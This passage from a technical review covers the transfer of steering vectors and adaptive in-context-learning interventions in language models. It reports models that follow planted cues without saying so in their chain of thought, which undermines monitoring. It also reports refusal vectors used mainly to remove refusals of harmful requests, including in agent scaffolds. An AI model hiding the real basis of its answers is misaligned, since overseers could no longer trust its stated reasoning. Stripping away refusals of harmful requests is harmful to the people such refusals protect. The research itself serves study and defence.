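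Transfer also occurs in the opposite direction, from logic to mathematics. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors extracted from logical reasoning tasks improved results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) reports that a single vector raised scores by 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 in code generation and 12.3 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. However, that vector is a difference between two models' weights, and changing every weight matrix can alter a model in far more ways than adding one list of numbers to its activations.

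Improvements from trained vectors can also be too large to reflect better reasoning alone. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, which raised the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score on one set of mathematics problems from 1% to 57%. The model's weights didn't change, so it must already have known most of the mathematics it needed for that score. The vector more likely got it to attempt the problems properly and state its answers in the expected form, help that would also carry over to logic and coding.

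## Transfer of traits to new prompts, writing tasks and agents

A vector for a trait, such as flattery or a willingness to accept correction, is only useful if it works on whatever the model is doing. Most later research on whether trait vectors work this broadly starts from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-choice questions. A language model wrote nearly all of the datasets, each to test for one trait or opinion. The steered models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

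For each dataset, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured the logit difference that Braun also used (trait answer minus other answer), then fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the logit difference is −2 at strength −1, −1 at strength 0 and 1.5 at strength 1, the slope is 1.75. A negative slope means that increasing the strength moves the model away from the trait answer.

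### Backwards steering and answer letters

The average slope for a dataset hides a lot of variation between questions. When Tan and colleagues computed a slope for each question separately, every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. These were held-out questions in the same format as those used to make the vector. Braun later found that about a third of questions go the wrong way, a lower figure because it is an average over datasets.

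In many of the worst datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, which suggests that something splits the questions into two groups. This may be the label on the desired answer. Tan and colleagues randomised whether this answer was A or B, and also whether it was "Yes" or "No" in datasets with such answers, but steering still worked better towards one label than the other. It usually worked better towards "Yes" than "No", while the favoured letter depended on the dataset. For example, the favoured letter was B when steering towards a neutral kind of corrigibility and A when steering towards self-awareness.

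Such a bias can reverse a vector's effect on half the questions. If a vector has a real effect of 0.5 on the trait and also pushes towards the letter A by 0.8, the slope is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 on questions where A is the desired answer and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 where B is. The average over a balanced dataset is still 0.5, so the vector looks moderately successful even though it pushes away from the desired answer whenever that answer is B.

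Balancing the letters doesn't prevent this, though the reason is less clear. Balancing cancels a difference between the letters only if it is equally large in both halves of the data. If the letter component is +3 in pairs where A is the desired answer and −2 in pairs where B is, an average of +0.5 remains. The later layers may also respond more strongly to the trait when it comes with one letter. Tan and colleagues didn't determine which of these happens. The label explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others, so it can't be the only cause.

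Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, examined a more extreme case, in which the letters were not balanced at all. They used NormBank, a collection of situations in which some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. When making the vectors, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters in the test questions without changing the vectors. A vector towards "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it carries the meaning, but should still favour C if it carries the letter.

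The table gives the average shift over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three contrasts between labels, as a change in log-likelihood:

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
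| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors mostly carried a preference for an option's label. When Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had favoured C favoured Z or 3, even when that option was in a different row. So the vectors had picked up something like "the third label", which is more abstract than a preference for one token. A component with 15.4% of a vector's squared length alone produced 96.3% of this effect.

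This is roughly the result that unbalanced letters should produce, and it doesn't explain the bias that Tan and colleagues found after balancing. The result also varied between tasks. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, acceptable or good, the vectors' effect depended more on an answer's meaning than on its letter. But Gao and colleagues steered the middle layers for this task and layers about three quarters of the way up for NormBank. They had found that the letter matters mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference.

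### New instructions around the same questions

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues kept the questions the same and added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. In one condition, they took the vector from plain prompts and tested it on prompts with an instruction to suppress the trait. In the hardest conditions, they took the vector from prompts with a system instruction encouraging the trait and applied it to prompts with a user instruction discouraging it, or the reverse.

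Traits that were easy to steer in the original prompts were usually easy to steer in the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability in the two sets of prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation only measures whether the order of the traits stays the same, so it would be 1 even if every slope fell by half. Slopes were lower on average in the new prompts, particularly for Qwen, and fell far more for some traits than for others.

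Tan and colleagues also defined a measure that allows for how steerable the new setting is:

relative steerability = (slope in the new setting with the old vector) / (slope in the new setting with a vector made there)

If the old vector has a slope of 0.6 in the new setting and a vector made there has a slope of 0.8, relative steerability is 0.75, meaning the old vector has three quarters of the new one's effect. By this measure, vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do. The correlations are weak, though, so similar behaviour is a poor predictor of whether a given vector will transfer.

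Results are similar for more recent models on new questions of the same kind. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven traits on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing the layer and strength for each trait on one set of questions and then testing them unchanged on another. The rank correlation between the gains on the two sets was 0.945.

Damage to other abilities was harder to control. Raj accepted a strength only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −1 percentage point on each of three standard knowledge and reasoning tests. On fresh questions, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met this limit and produced the trait. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The first figure is low partly because the tests are small. If steering changes 5% of the answers on 1,500 questions without making them worse on average,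 the standard error is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.6 points, and the interval reaches more than a point below zero, so a harmless setting could fail the 1-point limit. However, some settings that stayed within the limits damaged abilities outside the three tests, and the traits carried over unevenly to text the model wrote freely.

### From short answers to summaries and emails

A model needs only one token to choose between A and B, but a trait in a letter or report has to last for hundreds of tokens. It is also less clear where to read the vector from in longer writing. *Sweep Less, Steer More* compares three options: the model's state just before it starts writing, its state at the last token of the response, and the average of its states over the whole response.

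In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits, from a formal tone to the style of old-time radio. For each trait, the model answered short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the model's states over the responses and took the difference between the two averages as the vector. They then steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails from longer source texts.

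Even on the short questions, steering worked much better for some traits than for others. In both models, the ten traits that worked best included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten that worked worst included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences, third-person narration and the style of a tweet. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models already use often and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector is added with equal strength at every token. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and words that imitate sounds worked well only in Llama.

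Many scores changed a lot when the models switched to writing summaries and emails. In both models, scores fell sharply for second-person narration and for structure with headers, but rose sharply for tweet style. Scores fell for more traits in summaries than in emails.

The judge also changed between the two settings. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100 on the short questions, while GPT-4o scored it from −2 to 2 on the summaries and emails. There is no obvious way to convert between the scales. A text that neither shows nor violates a trait might get 0 on both, but 0 is the bottom of the first scale and the middle of the second. A uniform difference between the judges couldn't make some traits rise while others fell, but the judges may also disagree about particular traits, such as what counts as the style of a tweet. Scoring the short answers with GPT-4o as well would have separated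 the effect of the judge from the effect of the task.

Another difficulty is that the comparison doesn't subtract the unsteered model's scores from those of the steered texts. An answer to "How can someone improve their public speaking skills?" will often address the reader as "you" even without steering. Suppose such answers score 70 for second-person narration without steering and 90 with it, while emails score 10 and 40. The steered emails then score 50 points lower than the steered answers, although steering added more to the emails (30 points) than to the answers (20). The gain for the tweet style could also reflect a difference in unsteered scores, because summaries are already short.

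Subbiah and colleagues also tuned each vector's layer and strength on a handful of the short questions, aiming for the strongest trait expression that left the text coherent. Picking the best result from a small sample inflates the starting score, so some decline on any new test is likely. The best strength may also differ for a long prompt. Therefore, only part of the observed losses can be due to vectors failing to transfer.

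A user might also want to combine traits, such as emails that are informal, short and full of questions. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of combining two vectors on the short questions, and the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. Only methods that scaled the vectors to equal length and then averaged them kept the text coherent in both models. However, averaging four vectors at the same overall strength means each contributes only a quarter of what it would alone. With four traits at once, most methods left no visible sign of the traits in the summaries and emails.

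### From chat to agents

In July 2026, the first systematic test of whether steering transfers from chat to agents used refusal vectors, mostly to stop models from refusing harmful requests. Each model received the same 200 requests both as ordinary chat messages and inside a ReAct scaffold, a common agent format in which the model writes a thought, chooses an action with a software tool and then reads the result. The tools were dummies that always returned the same output. Random vectors of the same length served as a control.

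The measure was a gain ratio:

gain = (change in refusals as an agent) / (change in refusals in chat)

A gain of 1 means that steering carries over unchanged. The gain was 2.00 in Gemma 2 9B, 1.41 in Qwen 2.5 7B, close to 1 in three other models, and 0.43 in Yi 1.5 9B. It could not be estimated for three further models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the requests in chat, and any strength that had an effect removed nearly all the refusals at once. The gain also depended on the trait. In Qwen, a vector for flattery had a gain of 0.78 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.06).

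In each case, the model's residual stream still contained the added direction at nearly full strength or above, but the strength of the model's response changed. In Qwen, the best layer for steering was the same in both forms.

In Qwen, adding the parts of the agent prompt one at a time showed that the written thought-action-observation format caused nearly all of the increase. The agent's role description, the list of tools and the tool results made no clear difference. Steering only before the first tool result reproduced 88% of the increase, and steering only afterwards reproduced none. The format also accounted for the higher gain in Gemma and the lower one in Yi. For refusal, then, moving to an agent mattered mainly because it changed the prompt format. Whether a model refuses is usually settled at the start, so this may not hold for traits that have to persist through a long task.

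### Why one gain is not enough

A follow-up measured refusals over a wide range of steering strengths and found that the gain depends heavily on the strength at which it is measured. In every case with enough data, the same vector appeared to have a stronger effect in the agent at one strength and a weaker effect at another.

The table shows how this can happen. The refusal rates without steering, 72% in chat and 61% as an agent, are the measured ones for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the others are invented:

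| Strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals as an agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 61% | – |
| 4 | 62% | 41% | 20/10 = 2.0 |
| 8 | 32% | 11% | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| 12 | 2% | 1% | 60/70 = 0.86 |

The columns differ in two ways. The agent responds at a lower steering strength, which raises the gain. It also starts with fewer refusals, which lowers the gain once steering has removed almost all of them. We can't separate these two effects using a single ratio.

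The follow-up therefore compared midpoints, the strengths at which steering has half of its full effect. In the table, refusals fall to half their original rate at a strength of about 7.5 in chat and about 5.4 for the agent, so the agent needs weaker steering. In the real data, the agent's midpoint was clearly higher than in chat in one case, Llama 3.1 8B steered towards refusing, and clearly lower in four others. Two cases had nearly the same gain at certain strengths, although one agent needed stronger steering than in chat and the other needed weaker steering, so the gain alone would not have distinguished them.

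Relative steerability has a similar limitation. It can miss a change in the strength required to reach a given behaviour, because it is a ratio of two slopes and moving a straight line sideways doesn't change its slope.

In the midpoint comparison, the chat and agent prompts differed in more than the scaffold, because only the chat prompts contained an instruction that encouraged compliance. An earlier check found no clear effect of this difference, but it covered only one model at one strength. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a strength chosen in chat may not carry over to an agent than that agents as such are easier or harder to steer.

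### Does the vector fail, or does the setting resist?

A vector may work in one setting and not in another because it carries content from its original setting. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by making a vector in every setting and applying each one in all the others.

Nguyen and colleagues studied whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions a cue in the prompt. To multiple-choice questions they added cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, a line of hidden metadata or an unethical insider tip. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue, which makes their reasoning less useful for monitoring them. The researchers made vectors from the difference between reasoning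 that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't. They used four cues on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They also used the professor cue on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and BBH, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

Steering worked reliably only in the largest of the three models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. The GPQA figure is a net change, since 22% of the answers began to mention the cue and 16% stopped.

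On MMLU, adding the vector reduced the share of cue-matching answers that failed to mention the cue from 31% to 5%. The share of all answers that matched the cue barely changed, from 32% to 35%. The vector therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making the cue more noticeable, which would have led the model to follow it more often as well.

Nguyen and colleagues examined what predicts a vector's effect when it is applied outside its original setting. The effect correlated strongly with that of a vector made in the new setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

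The high correlations are partly an artefact, because both effects in the new setting are measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happens to mention the cue less often than usual on those questions, both effects look larger. When Nguyen and colleagues computed the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. They attribute the rest of the gap to noise in the smaller samples, and after a standard correction for this noise, both correlations were compatible with 1. The correction is imprecise for the cues, where the effects were mostly small. The evidence across datasets is stronger but relies on one very responsive case, Gemma on MMLU.

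How Nguyen and colleagues made the vector also mattered little. On MMLU, four methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points in Gemma. One used invented answers in place of the model's own, and another trained the vector towards a general resolution to consider any hints, without naming a cue. They used the same layer for all four methods but chose it separately for each combination of model, dataset and cue, which makes it hard to say why MMLU responded best. However, vectors transferred from other combinations kept the layers chosen there and still had similar effects on the same questions, so the choice of layer probably isn't the main reason.

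A vector can transfer completely and still produce a smaller gain on the new task, because some tasks respond less to this kind of steering. Suppose a vector made on MMLU produces a gain of 26 points there and only 6 on GPQA. A vector made on GPQA also produces a gain of only 6 points on GPQA, so relative steerability is 1 and the transfer is complete.

When a vector fails in a new setting, either the vector doesn't transfer or the setting is hard to steer with any vector. Telling these apart requires a vector made in the new setting. Subbiah and colleagues made no vectors from summaries or emails, so summaries may resist a header structure whatever the source of the vector. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the same datasets were easy to steer in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. But each dataset supplied both the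 vector and the test questions, so we can't tell from that correlation which of the two made some datasets easier to steer.

The vector can still be at fault. Gao and colleagues' vectors followed the third label after its meaning had changed, and the function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues made from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket in prompts that needed a word. In both cases, the vectors carried unwanted content about the form of the answer, and that form had a different meaning or no use in the new prompts. Nguyen and colleagues changed the cue and the subject of the questions, but the model always reasoned in writing and then chose an option. Their vectors may also have carried content about that form, but the test would not have revealed it.

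## Interventions that adapt to the input

In-Context Routing, by Li and colleagues, changes the attention logits, and Attention-Patching, by Woo and colleagues, changes the attention output. Both apply corrections that vary with the input, unlike a fixed steering vector. They learn these corrections from prompts with demonstrations and then apply them to prompts without demonstrations.

An intervention can adapt to the input without transferring to new tasks. For example, a correction can differ between "big →" and "old →" and still be useless for translation. The mathematics vector of Le and colleagues was fixed, yet it helped with logic and coding.

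### In-Context Routing

Li and colleagues prepare their method in three steps:

1. They build 30,000 prompts from five datasets, each with five demonstrations per class and a question from the same dataset.
2. At the last token of each prompt, they record the query and the key in every layer, joining those of all the heads into one long query and one long key.
3. In each layer, they run a principal component analysis on the pooled queries and another on the pooled keys. They keep the first eight directions of each, u₁ to u₈ for queries and w₁ to w₈ for keys, as the columns of two matrices, U_q and U_k.

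When the model later answers a question without demonstrations, the method adds this matrix to its attention logits:

(QU_q) diag(α) (KU_k)ᵀ

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens in the prompt, and diag(α) is a matrix with eight weights on its diagonal. For one pair of tokens, the formula gives

extra logit(i, j) = α₁(q_i · u₁)(k_j · w₁) + … + α₈(q_i · u₈)(k_j · w₈)

Each term depends on both the query of token i and the key of token j.

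In the earlier example with tokens A and B, no fixed shift could raise A's weight on "cold" and lower B's. Routing can do this with a single direction. Take u = w = (0.71, −0.71) and α = 1, and let queries and keys equal the states, as before:

| | Extra logits ("cold", "big") | Logits after | Weight on "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.25, −0.5 | 2.75, 2 | 50% → 68% |
| Token B | −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 4 | 12% → 3% |

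With α = −1, the weight would fall for A and rise for B.

A small trained network, the router, sets α separately for each question. A frozen text encoder, MiniLM, turns the question into a vector, which the router uses to compute eight weights between −1 and 1 for each layer and a gate between 0 and 1 for each attention head. The gate multiplies the extra logits, so heads in the same layer can receive different amounts of the same bias but never opposite biases. Li and colleagues apply this method only in the last third of the layers.

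They train the router on 25,000 labelled questions, 5,000 from each dataset, and leave the language model unchanged. The training objective mainly aims to make the right answer more probable. Its other terms penalise large values of α, open gates, and routing that makes the model less certain than before.

Since the prompt contains no demonstrations at this stage, routing can only redistribute attention among the tokens of the question. The benchmark prompts list the possible answers, so the router could, for example, direct more attention to that list.

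### How much depends on the directions and the router

Li and colleagues varied the parts of their method on Llama 2 7B. The table gives average accuracy on the five training tasks, the three unseen tasks closest to them and the four further away:

| Version | Training tasks | Near unseen tasks | Far unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.4% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Full method, 8 directions | 67.7% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
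| 4 directions | 67.8% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| 12 directions | 53.2% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| 8 random directions | 63.9% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| α spread evenly over directions | 53.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Gates spread evenly over heads | 54.4% | 53.3% | 45.3% |

In the most informative comparison, which uses random directions, the router keeps about two thirds of the gain on the training tasks, so it can make good use of almost any eight directions when it has labelled data for the task. But it loses nearly all of the gain on unseen tasks, which is good evidence that the directions taken from demonstrations contain something that several tasks share.

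With twelve directions, accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model, even on the training tasks. This must be a failure of training, because the twelve include the original eight, and the router could have recovered the full method by setting the other four weights to zero. Li and colleagues also suspect that the extra weights were under-trained.

Spreading α evenly across directions removes the whole average gain. Li and colleagues kept the overall size of α and removed the differences between directions, so the test shows that some directions should count more than others, but not that α has to change with the input. Testing that would require a comparison with a router trained to give one set of unequal weights for all questions. Even with those fixed weights, the extra logits would vary with the tokens, because they contain q_i and k_j. If both α and the gates were constant, the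 method would amount to a permanent low-rank edit of M, the matrix that turns two states into a logit.

The gain on the far tasks is fragile. Li and colleagues tried 16 variations on this model, and in twelve of them the average on the far tasks was no higher than without any intervention. Some of these were unpromising from the start, such as routing in the early layers, but others were small changes. Removing the penalty on uncertainty lowered the average from 52.0% to 46.5%, and removing the penalty on open gates lowered it to 42.1%. Two of the four far datasets are small, so these averages have a sampling error of about two points if a fifth of the answers change.

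Four and eight directions do equally well on the training tasks, but only eight help on the far tasks. Someone without labelled examples from tasks like the far ones would have no way to choose between four and eight. Li and colleagues don't describe any separate unseen tasks for choosing the number of directions, so the gain they report may be somewhat too high.

The choice of training tasks also matters. When Li and colleagues used only the three classification datasets, for news topics, film reviews and question types, the average on the far tasks was 45.4%. Adding the two multiple-choice datasets raised it to 52.0%. COPA rose the most, from 57% to 68%. It uses the same two-option answer format as PIQA, one of the added datasets. When they added the two datasets to the router's training but not to the extraction of directions, COPA still reached 65%. Most of the improvement on COPA therefore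 seems to come from training the router on labelled questions of a similar form.

The text encoder could also produce such similarities. MiniLM's embeddings easily separate film reviews from science questions, so the router could learn one setting per training dataset and reuse the setting of whichever dataset a new question resembles. Li and colleagues found some signs of this. The importance of the eight directions for MR, a set of film reviews, correlated most with their importance for SST-2 and TREC, while the patterns for COPA and the science questions were closer to those for CSQA and PIQA. Reusing the setting of the closest training dataset is a useful form of transfer, but it would work less well on a task unlike any of the five training datasets.

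### Attention-Patching

Woo and colleagues learn how demonstrations change the attention output and then reproduce that change without the demonstrations. For each task, they choose a fixed set of demonstrations, five per class, and 25 other labelled examples per class for calibration. The model processes every calibration example twice, with and without the demonstrations in front of it. At each token of the example, they record two things in each layer:

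- z, the joined outputs of the attention heads in the run without demonstrations, before the layer multiplies them by its output matrix W_O
- δ, the difference that the demonstrations make to the attention output

They then look for a matrix ΔW and a vector Δb that predict δ from z. Over all N recorded tokens, they minimise

(1/N) · Σ |zΔW + Δb − δ|² + ρ |ΔW|²

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty ρ on large entries in the matrix. The solution has a direct formula, so the method needs no gradient training.

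A case with single numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose demonstrations change the output by 4 at a token where z = 1, and by 0 at a token where z = 3:

| Penalty ρ | ΔW | Δb | Correction at z = 1 | Correction at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Very large | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without a penalty, both corrections are exact. As the penalty grows, ΔW shrinks to zero, and the method reduces to adding the average change everywhere, as an ordinary steering vector does. Woo and colleagues point out that this average has the same form as the vector in contrastive activation addition. Their default penalty is small (0.001).

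A linear formula is a reasonable guess because demonstrations multiply the query's own contribution to a head's output, z, by 1 − μ, where μ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. The change they cause therefore contains the term −μz. A matrix can subtract a fraction of z, which a fixed vector can't do. The fit is approximate because μ differs from token to token and demonstrations can also change the keys and values of the query's own tokens.

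Woo and colleagues fit the layers in order, with the earlier corrections already active, so that each layer is fitted to the states it will receive. They then choose a strength α between 0.001 and 1 on 100 further labelled examples, and add αΔW to the output matrix and αΔb to its bias. This makes the correction part of the model's weights, but it can still depend on the input because the weights multiply z.

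### What the input-dependent part adds

On Llama 3.2 3B, the version with only a fixed vector averaged 72.8% and the full method 80.7%, as reported earlier. That gap overstates the benefit of adapting to the input, because the fixed vector was a plain average and better fixed vectors exist. Woo and colleagues tested six vector methods on the same twelve datasets, again making every vector from the task it was tested on. The table includes the best of the six for each model:

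| Model | No demonstrations | Written demonstrations | Best vector method | Attention-Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.7% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 61.0% | 68.5% | 70.1% | 70.4% |

Attention-Patching leads the best vector by 4.1 points in Llama and 3.2 in the smaller Gemma, but by no more than one point in the other three models. In Qwen, the lead is only 0.3 points, although the gaps on individual datasets are much larger, with Attention-Patching 20 points ahead on COPA and 16 behind on CB.

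However, the best vector method varies by model. Linear Task Vectors came first in Llama and the smaller Gemma. Iterative Vectors, which refine activation differences over several rounds, came first in the other three models, but in Llama they scored below the model without demonstrations. Averaged over all five models, both methods scored about 77%, and Attention-Patching scored 80%. Its main advantage may therefore be that it works about equally well in all five.

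The paraphrase test MRPC distorts the averages. Soft injection, a method described below, scores exactly 68.4% on it in every run in four of the five models, while Iterative Vectors score exactly 31.6% in every run in Llama. The two figures add up to 100%, so the model must have been giving the same answer to every question in these runs. Attention-Patching scores 68.7% in Llama, hardly better than always answering "paraphrase". With written demonstrations the model scores only 50.7%, which lowers their average considerably. Without MRPC, Attention-Patching leads written demonstrations by 0.6 points in Llama instead of 2.1, and in Qwen it falls slightly behind them. Its lead over the best vector in Llama shrinks from 4.1 to 2.7 points.

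Attention-Patching's advantage over fixed vectors is clearer in longer answers. Without demonstrations, Llama solved 51% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Attention-Patching used 32 calibration examples to raise this to 70%, matching written demonstrations. In-context vectors reached 52%, and Linear Task Vectors lowered the score to about 41%. On translation into Korean, a standard quality score rose from 47 to about 77 with Attention-Patching and stayed at 46 with in-context vectors. But in the larger Gemma, Attention-Patching improved the GSM8K score only about half as much as written demonstrations did.

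Woo and colleagues also rebuilt the matrix ΔW gradually from its strongest directions. As they added directions, average accuracy in Llama rose from 73.0% with none to 80.7%, while the cosine similarity between the average correction and the plain steering vector fell from 0.64 to 0.44.

### Between a vector and a matrix

Soft injection allows some adaptation with far fewer free numbers. Park and Rhee (2025), in *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, average each attention head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations. When the model processes a prompt without demonstrations, they mix this average t into the head's own output o, once, at the last token of the prompt:

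o → (1 − α)o + αt

Each head has its own α between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and is trained for 400 steps on labelled examples. The intervention adds α(t − o) to the current output o, so the correction depends on that output. With t = 6 and α = 0.25, an output of 2 rises to 3, and an output of 10 falls to 9.

Across 57 short tasks and 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, soft injection beat prompts with ten demonstrations by 10.1% to 13.9%, depending on the model. Part of this gain must come from extra labelled data, since the training uses many more examples than the ten in a prompt. Some of the results also look as if they came from shortcuts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the alphabetically first of five words in 90.5% of cases but the first of three in only 57.1%, although three words should be easier.

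I2CL, soft injection and Attention-Patching all apply a correction that is linear in the layer's attention output, apart from a constant. They differ in how flexible the correction is. I2CL has one factor per layer for the attention output, soft injection has one per head, and Attention-Patching has a matrix per layer. In tests by Woo and colleagues, accuracy rose in that order in all five models. In Llama, for example, I2CL averaged 74.6%, soft injection 77.9% and Attention-Patching 80.7%.

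More freedom can't be the whole explanation, because the best fixed vectors beat soft injection in three of the five models. The fitting method also matters. LoRA, trained with gradient steps on the same output matrices and with the same number of examples per class, reached only 77.1% in Llama. Ridge regression apparently works better with so few examples.

Class-conditional context vectors adapt to the input only if their weights change with it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task-Level Context*, make a separate vector for each class, such as one for positive and one for negative reviews, and add all of them in a single run of the model. They report better results than with one vector per task on several text classification benchmarks, and a higher average than written demonstrations on most models. If the weights are fixed, adding several fixed vectors is the same as adding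 one. For example, if the class vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and their weights are 0.5 and 1, every input receives (1, 1). The improvement would then come from a better choice of fixed vector.

### Context as a change of weights

Attention-Patching turns the effect of demonstrations into a change of weights. A theoretical result by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, shows that such a change always exists for a single token. They consider the first matrix W of the feed-forward layer, in a simplified layer without the residual stream. Let a be the attention output at some token without the context, and δ the change that the context makes to it. The smallest change to W that has the same effect as the context is

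ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = |a|², the result is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The feed-forward layer therefore computes exactly what it would with the context present. The change has rank one, however long the context is.

The change is specific to its token, though. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then ΔW turns (2, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. But it adds nothing at a token with a = (0, 3) and adds (0, 2) at a token with a = (4, 0), regardless of what the context would have done there. Dherin and colleagues also note that the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, even in an untrained model. It expresses a context's effect as a change in weights but doesn't explain why that effect is useful. However, they show that in a simplified model with linear attention, suitable weights make the change equivalent to one step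 of gradient descent on the demonstrations.

In layers with a residual stream, the effect of a context is exactly equivalent to changing the weight matrix and adding a vector. Dherin and colleagues compare this added vector to a steering vector. On this account, a steering vector alone leaves out part of what a context does. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position, later layers and more realistic designs.

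Using the idea in practice requires a single weight change that works for many tokens. Dherin and colleagues approximate it with what they call a thought patch. Woo and colleagues tested a later version of this method, which improved Mistral and the larger Gemma but made the three smaller models worse. In Llama, it lowered accuracy on science questions from 87% to 46%. Evidently, a single change can work poorly across tokens even when the formula for each token is exact.

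### Does adapting help with new tasks?

Woo and colleagues fitted Attention-Patching separately to each dataset, so it adapts only within a task. On a new task, an adaptive correction could do more harm than a fixed one. In the example with single numbers, the exact fit was 6 − 2z for z between 1 and 3. If another task produced z = 10, the correction would be −14, while the fixed vector would still add 2.

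Soft injection also appears to be task-specific. Park and Rhee found that the choice of heads carried over between similar tasks but not between dissimilar ones. Any new task would also require recording the averages t again.

In-Context Routing is designed to have both properties, and it outperformed the three vector methods on unseen tasks. But its router was trained on 25,000 labelled questions from five tasks, and LoRA, trained on examples from the same five datasets, achieved between half and three quarters of In-Context Routing's gain without routing. On unseen tasks, LoRA gained 4.6 points in Qwen 2.5 and 1.5 in Llama 3.1, compared with 6.2 and 2.9 for In-Context Routing.

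Two further comparisons would help to separate the causes. Training a single fixed vector on the same 25,000 questions would show what pooled data can achieve without adapting to the input. Fitting Attention-Patching to all five datasets at once would test an intervention that adapts to the input without changing the attention logits. Neither group of researchers reports either comparison.

### Cost, data and interpretability

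The methods differ greatly in size. The table assumes a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, such as Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Numbers to store | Labelled data | For a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at one layer | 4,096 | From one prompt to hundreds of examples | New vector |
| Soft injection | About 132,000 | 50 prompts with ten demonstrations, plus training examples | New averages and training |
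| Attention-Patching | About 537 million | 30 examples per class, plus 100 | New fit |
| In-Context Routing | About 2 million, plus the router and text encoder | 30,000 prompts and 25,000 questions, once | Nothing |

A model that keeps its demonstrations in memory stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. By Li and colleagues' formula, the directions for In-Context Routing take up as much memory as the keys and values of eight tokens.

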